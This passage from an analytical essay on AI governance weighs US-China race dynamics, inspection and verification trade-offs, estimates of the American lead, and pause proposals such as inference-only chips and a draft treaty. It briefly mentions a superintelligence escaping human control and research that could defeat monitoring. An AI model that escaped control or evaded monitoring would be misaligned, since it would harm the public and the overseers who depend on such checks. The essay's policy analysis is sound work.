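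Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publishing everyone's capabilities has two opposite effects. States compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they learn they are close. Unless the race is highly decisive, the first effect is larger, so public information is safer than private information. They quote Albert Einstein, who later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

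They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one. This describes recent frontier models fairly well, since companies have a reasonable idea of what more computing power will give them. Reaching superintelligence may depend much more on luck. Because nobody knows which description fits the rest of the race, it is uncertain whether publishing more about capabilities would calm it.

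In these models, the effect of a lead also depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that between moderately hostile rivals, the country that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the same line of work as showing that a wide gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. An American lead might therefore make Beijing cautious or desperate, depending on how bad it thinks an American victory would be.

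### Why states seldom accept enough inspection

If checking conduct can replace knowing intentions, why have states so seldom agreed to it? Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the reason isn't fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, because a state can show that it is complying by giving the other side enough access to its territory. With sufficient monitoring, they write, "there is no need for trust", and it doesn't matter whether either side has aggressive aims. This contradicts the claim that confidence requires knowing a rival's intentions.

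Inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base has no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. A workable deal has to give inspectors enough access to deter cheating without making the inspected state an easy target, and sometimes no level of access does both.

Invented numbers can illustrate their model. Suppose one side can run a secret arms programme that costs 2 and has a 10% chance of producing a weapon before the other side can next react. If the weapon is worth 100, cheating brings an average gain of 8, before counting the possible loss of the deal. The deal is worth 20, and the cheating side loses it if it builds the weapon (which everyone then sees) or if monitors catch it trying. It will comply only if cheating carries at least a 40% chance of losing the deal, so the monitors have to catch about a third of the attempts that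 haven't yet succeeded.

Satellites and spies might catch only a tenth of violations, while inspectors might catch half. Admitting inspectors would then solve the problem of cheating. But if the inspectors also learned enough to make a surprise attack worth more to their government than the deal, their government would attack and break the deal.

Coe and Vaynman present evidence from three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries:

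- Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide.
- Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful limits covered only the construction of large warships, which spies could count.
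- During the Cold War, most American-Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The two countries accepted inspections in the rare cases where they thought the security risk was fairly mild.

Three episodes can't prove a general law, and all of these governments had other reasons to distrust each other. But the warship example suggests that an AI agreement could limit the number or size of the largest data centres. Like large warships, they are hard to hide, so this limit would need less inspection than a limit on what they compute, though it would restrict harmless work as well as dangerous work.

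Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the United States and China could slow AI development without waiting for new technology, by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Auditors could learn far more than satellite photographs show about whether a company was secretly training a stronger model. But their access would make the problem Coe and Vaynman describe acute. An auditor whom Beijing trusted would be unwelcome at OpenAI because they might learn which flaws its models could find in Chinese computer systems, and an auditor whom Washington trusted would be just as unwelcome at DeepSeek.

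### Whether AI is too widely used to control

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They examined two features of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. The harder it is for outsiders to distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, the more monitoring an agreement needs. The more widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, the more unrelated secrets an inspector might see.

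| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: intelligence or limited inspections can be enough |
| Military use is hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections but can often accept them | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right combination the "dead zone", and AI seems to belong there. The same model can write software for a bank and for a missile laboratory, and the data centre that runs it may hold the records of thousands of other customers.

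However, negotiators can limit something narrower than AI as a whole. A training run that occupies 100,000 chips for months is easier to distinguish from answering users' questions than a military chatbot is from a civilian one, and only a few companies attempt such runs. A limit on the largest training runs would therefore be more like nuclear arms control, which is difficult but has sometimes worked. The comparison isn't perfect, because a company can switch many of its chips from serving customers to training a new model. Vaynman and Volpe treat this kind of quick conversion as a factor that makes deception easier.

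Uncertainty can even help states reach agreement. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that a change of leader or social unrest sometimes leads to arms control because rivals no longer know what to expect. States that used to rely on informal understandings sign lightly monitored agreements as a hedge, while states that had expected to be deceived take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. Arms control is still rare, so uncertainty does not reliably lead to it, but these cases are hard to reconcile with the claim that states must know each other's intentions first.

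### Whether the United States could slow down alone

The claim that an actor will hold back only if its rivals do assumes that it would lose its lead by holding back alone. In December 2026, ChinaTalk published estimates that cast doubt on this assumption. It estimated that Chinese models are about six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American progress. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride close behind others to save energy. Drafting includes distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), buying training data after the price has fallen, and copying methods that others have already tested.

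The estimate relies partly on work by IFP, an American think tank. IFP calculates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks distillation cuts that lead in half.

ChinaTalk considers two policies for restraining American companies. If the government limited their computing power or their use of AI to do AI research, they would lose part of their lead, but probably not all of it. If they had to hold finished models back for longer, their true lead might not shrink, because Chinese companies would also wait longer for new models to copy. ChinaTalk doesn't count the second policy as pacing, because it wouldn't slow the development of capabilities inside American companies.

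The figures also suggest how far limits on computing power could go. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, and if all four are worth the same, each is worth a little over three months. American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about half of their present lead. If they gave up three-quarters, they would lose almost all of it, unless Chinese companies also learned less from them than before.

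Recent events give some support to the idea that Chinese companies depend on American ones. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites unnamed people who say Zhipu missed its November target for its next flagship model, partly because of safeguards against distillation. Moonshot reportedly expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Moonshot has denied that its latest model owed its performance to distillation.

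This dependence may not last. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Zhipu and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei on this. If they succeed, the estimate of 13 to 14 months will prove too high, partly because American restrictions gave Chinese companies a reason to switch to Chinese hardware.

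Others think the American lead is too small to risk. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, and notes that four of the six most-used models on one popular platform in April were Chinese. The popularity of cheap, open models is weak evidence that they are nearly as capable as the best American ones. But if the gap is two months, even halving American computing power could erase that lead. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, estimated the lead at six to nine months and still concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

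It is also unclear whether any lead would be large enough to satisfy Washington. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, and wants to keep their lead "as large as possible". Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large that would be, and none had a clear answer. She argues that they worry about Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but can't turn the extra power into AI without more advanced chips.

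Qian attributes much of the resistance to anxiety, which better figures may not relieve. Her argument is persuasive about electricity, but a cautious official could accept it and still worry about what nobody has measured, such as Chinese companies' unreleased models. That official would be asking for certainty, and the game shows that restraint doesn't always require it.

A more serious objection comes from people who fear AI itself more than China's use of it. Even if ChinaTalk is right that the United States would keep its lead after slowing down, Chinese companies would still be developing the same dangerous capabilities. For someone who expects the first superintelligence to escape human control, the slowdown only delays the danger if a Chinese company builds it instead of an American one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,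 the draft treaty from November 2025, estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

That figure may be too low for overtaking the United States, because a Chinese company that had caught up would have nobody left to copy. But Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models, so a complete stop would use up the lead faster than a slowdown. The United States can probably hold back alone for some months, though a pause of several years would be much harder without China.

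### How much each proposal depends on knowledge of rivals

The main proposals differ in how much a government would have to find out about its rivals. Unilateral pacing would require the least information. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options, starting with a temporary, compulsory pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce the pause by making companies spend all their computing power on running existing models. The United States would need only a rough estimate of how far behind China was.

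*Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests a conditional pause. The American government would ask companies to stop any new training run above 10²⁷ calculations and urge other countries to do the same, indicating that it might lift the pause if they refused. The government could start the pause without knowing whether China would follow, but it would soon have to find out. This would use up some of the American lead to test whether China is willing to stop, and the result would be better evidence than speeches.

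More than two dozen researchers proposed the "hardwired" pause in October 2026. It would last about ten years and include both countries. Chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Fithian and his co-author Wesley Holliday told Nautilus that a few governments could control the supply, because one Dutch company makes all the most advanced chip-printing machines and one German company makes the mirrors inside them.

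| Proposal | What it restricts | What a government must know about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pacing | American frontier development | Roughly how far behind they are |
| Conditional pause | American training runs above 10²⁷ calculations | Whether they follow |
| Hardwired pause | Production and use of chips that can train frontier models | Where their chips are, what their factories make and how they use older chips |
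| November 2025 draft agreement | Training above 10²⁴ calculations, and some research | All of that, plus what their researchers are working on |

Inference-only chips would reduce the need for inspectors, since a data centre full of them could not easily switch to training. But Scher and Thiergart consider the idea only moderately feasible and estimate that it would take one to four years. They also warn that owners could probably adapt some of today's inference chips for training without much effort. In the meantime, both governments would still have to find the existing chips and check what they were being used for.

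The draft agreement is much stricter. Its limit on training would have prohibited DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval.

It also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or defeat the monitoring, because better methods would eventually make small training runs dangerous. This is the hardest part to verify. A few researchers with a new idea don't need a large building, so inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Checking what researchers do here comes close to checking what they think, so inspectors would again face the difficulty of knowing intentions.

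None of these proposals requires the United States and China to trust each other. Fithian says that he and Holliday assume each country wants to pause only if it can verify that the other is pausing. But they still assume that both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race. In the game, mutual restraint is worth 4 and mutual racing only 2. A government that preferred mutual racing would race even if it could see everything its rival did.

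Political unwillingness may currently be a bigger obstacle than uncertainty about intentions. Trump has said openly that he doesn't want to slow AI development, and Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of the plan. Both governments could change their minds after a disaster, or if restraint began to look achievable. Some of their reluctance may come from believing that the other would never agree, in which case a credible way to check compliance could make them more willing.

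Whoever proposes restraint also comes under suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company's June appeal closely followed its stock market filing. A Chinese official who shared this suspicion could still accept a limit on chips, because Anthropic's motives would not affect how many chips inspectors counted.

### The cost of waiting

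*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) warned that if governments wait until they understand their rivals better, they may no longer be able to restrain AI at all. Chips could spread to too many places to track, better methods could let small data centres train dangerous models, and companies could build a model that nobody can reliably contain. Society might also come to depend on AI so heavily that restraint becomes politically impossible.

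The speed of research makes waiting especially risky. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a training run that occupied 100,000 chips for four to six months would, two years later, need only 10,000 chips for about four to seven months. A training run that broke an agreement, and would once have taken years at a hidden site, could then be finished before anyone noticed.

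A finished model is even harder to control, because training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips but running it takes only a few. A government that deleted its most dangerous model could not convince a rival that it had, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

Barnett considers most of these technical changes difficult or almost impossible to reverse, but he thinks governments could later reverse a refusal to accept inspections or an unwillingness to enforce an agreement. A government that waits for political trust to improve may therefore lose the technical means to check anything before that happens. He also sees no clear point of no return, because nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many.

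In his warning, he assumes that governments would restrain AI mainly by limiting training, as in the draft agreement, which also came from his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away, or who would rely on legal liability, has less reason to hurry. But his recommendations are fairly modest compared with a pause. Governments would track existing chips, develop ways to monitor their use, require companies to report dangerous capabilities, and exchange information with other countries.

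Keeping the supply of chips concentrated is more awkward. Barnett wants governments to let chipmaking equipment spread only to countries that would probably accept inspections later. An American official who followed this advice would have to decide now whether China is one of them, and refusing to sell might make China less willing to cooperate later.
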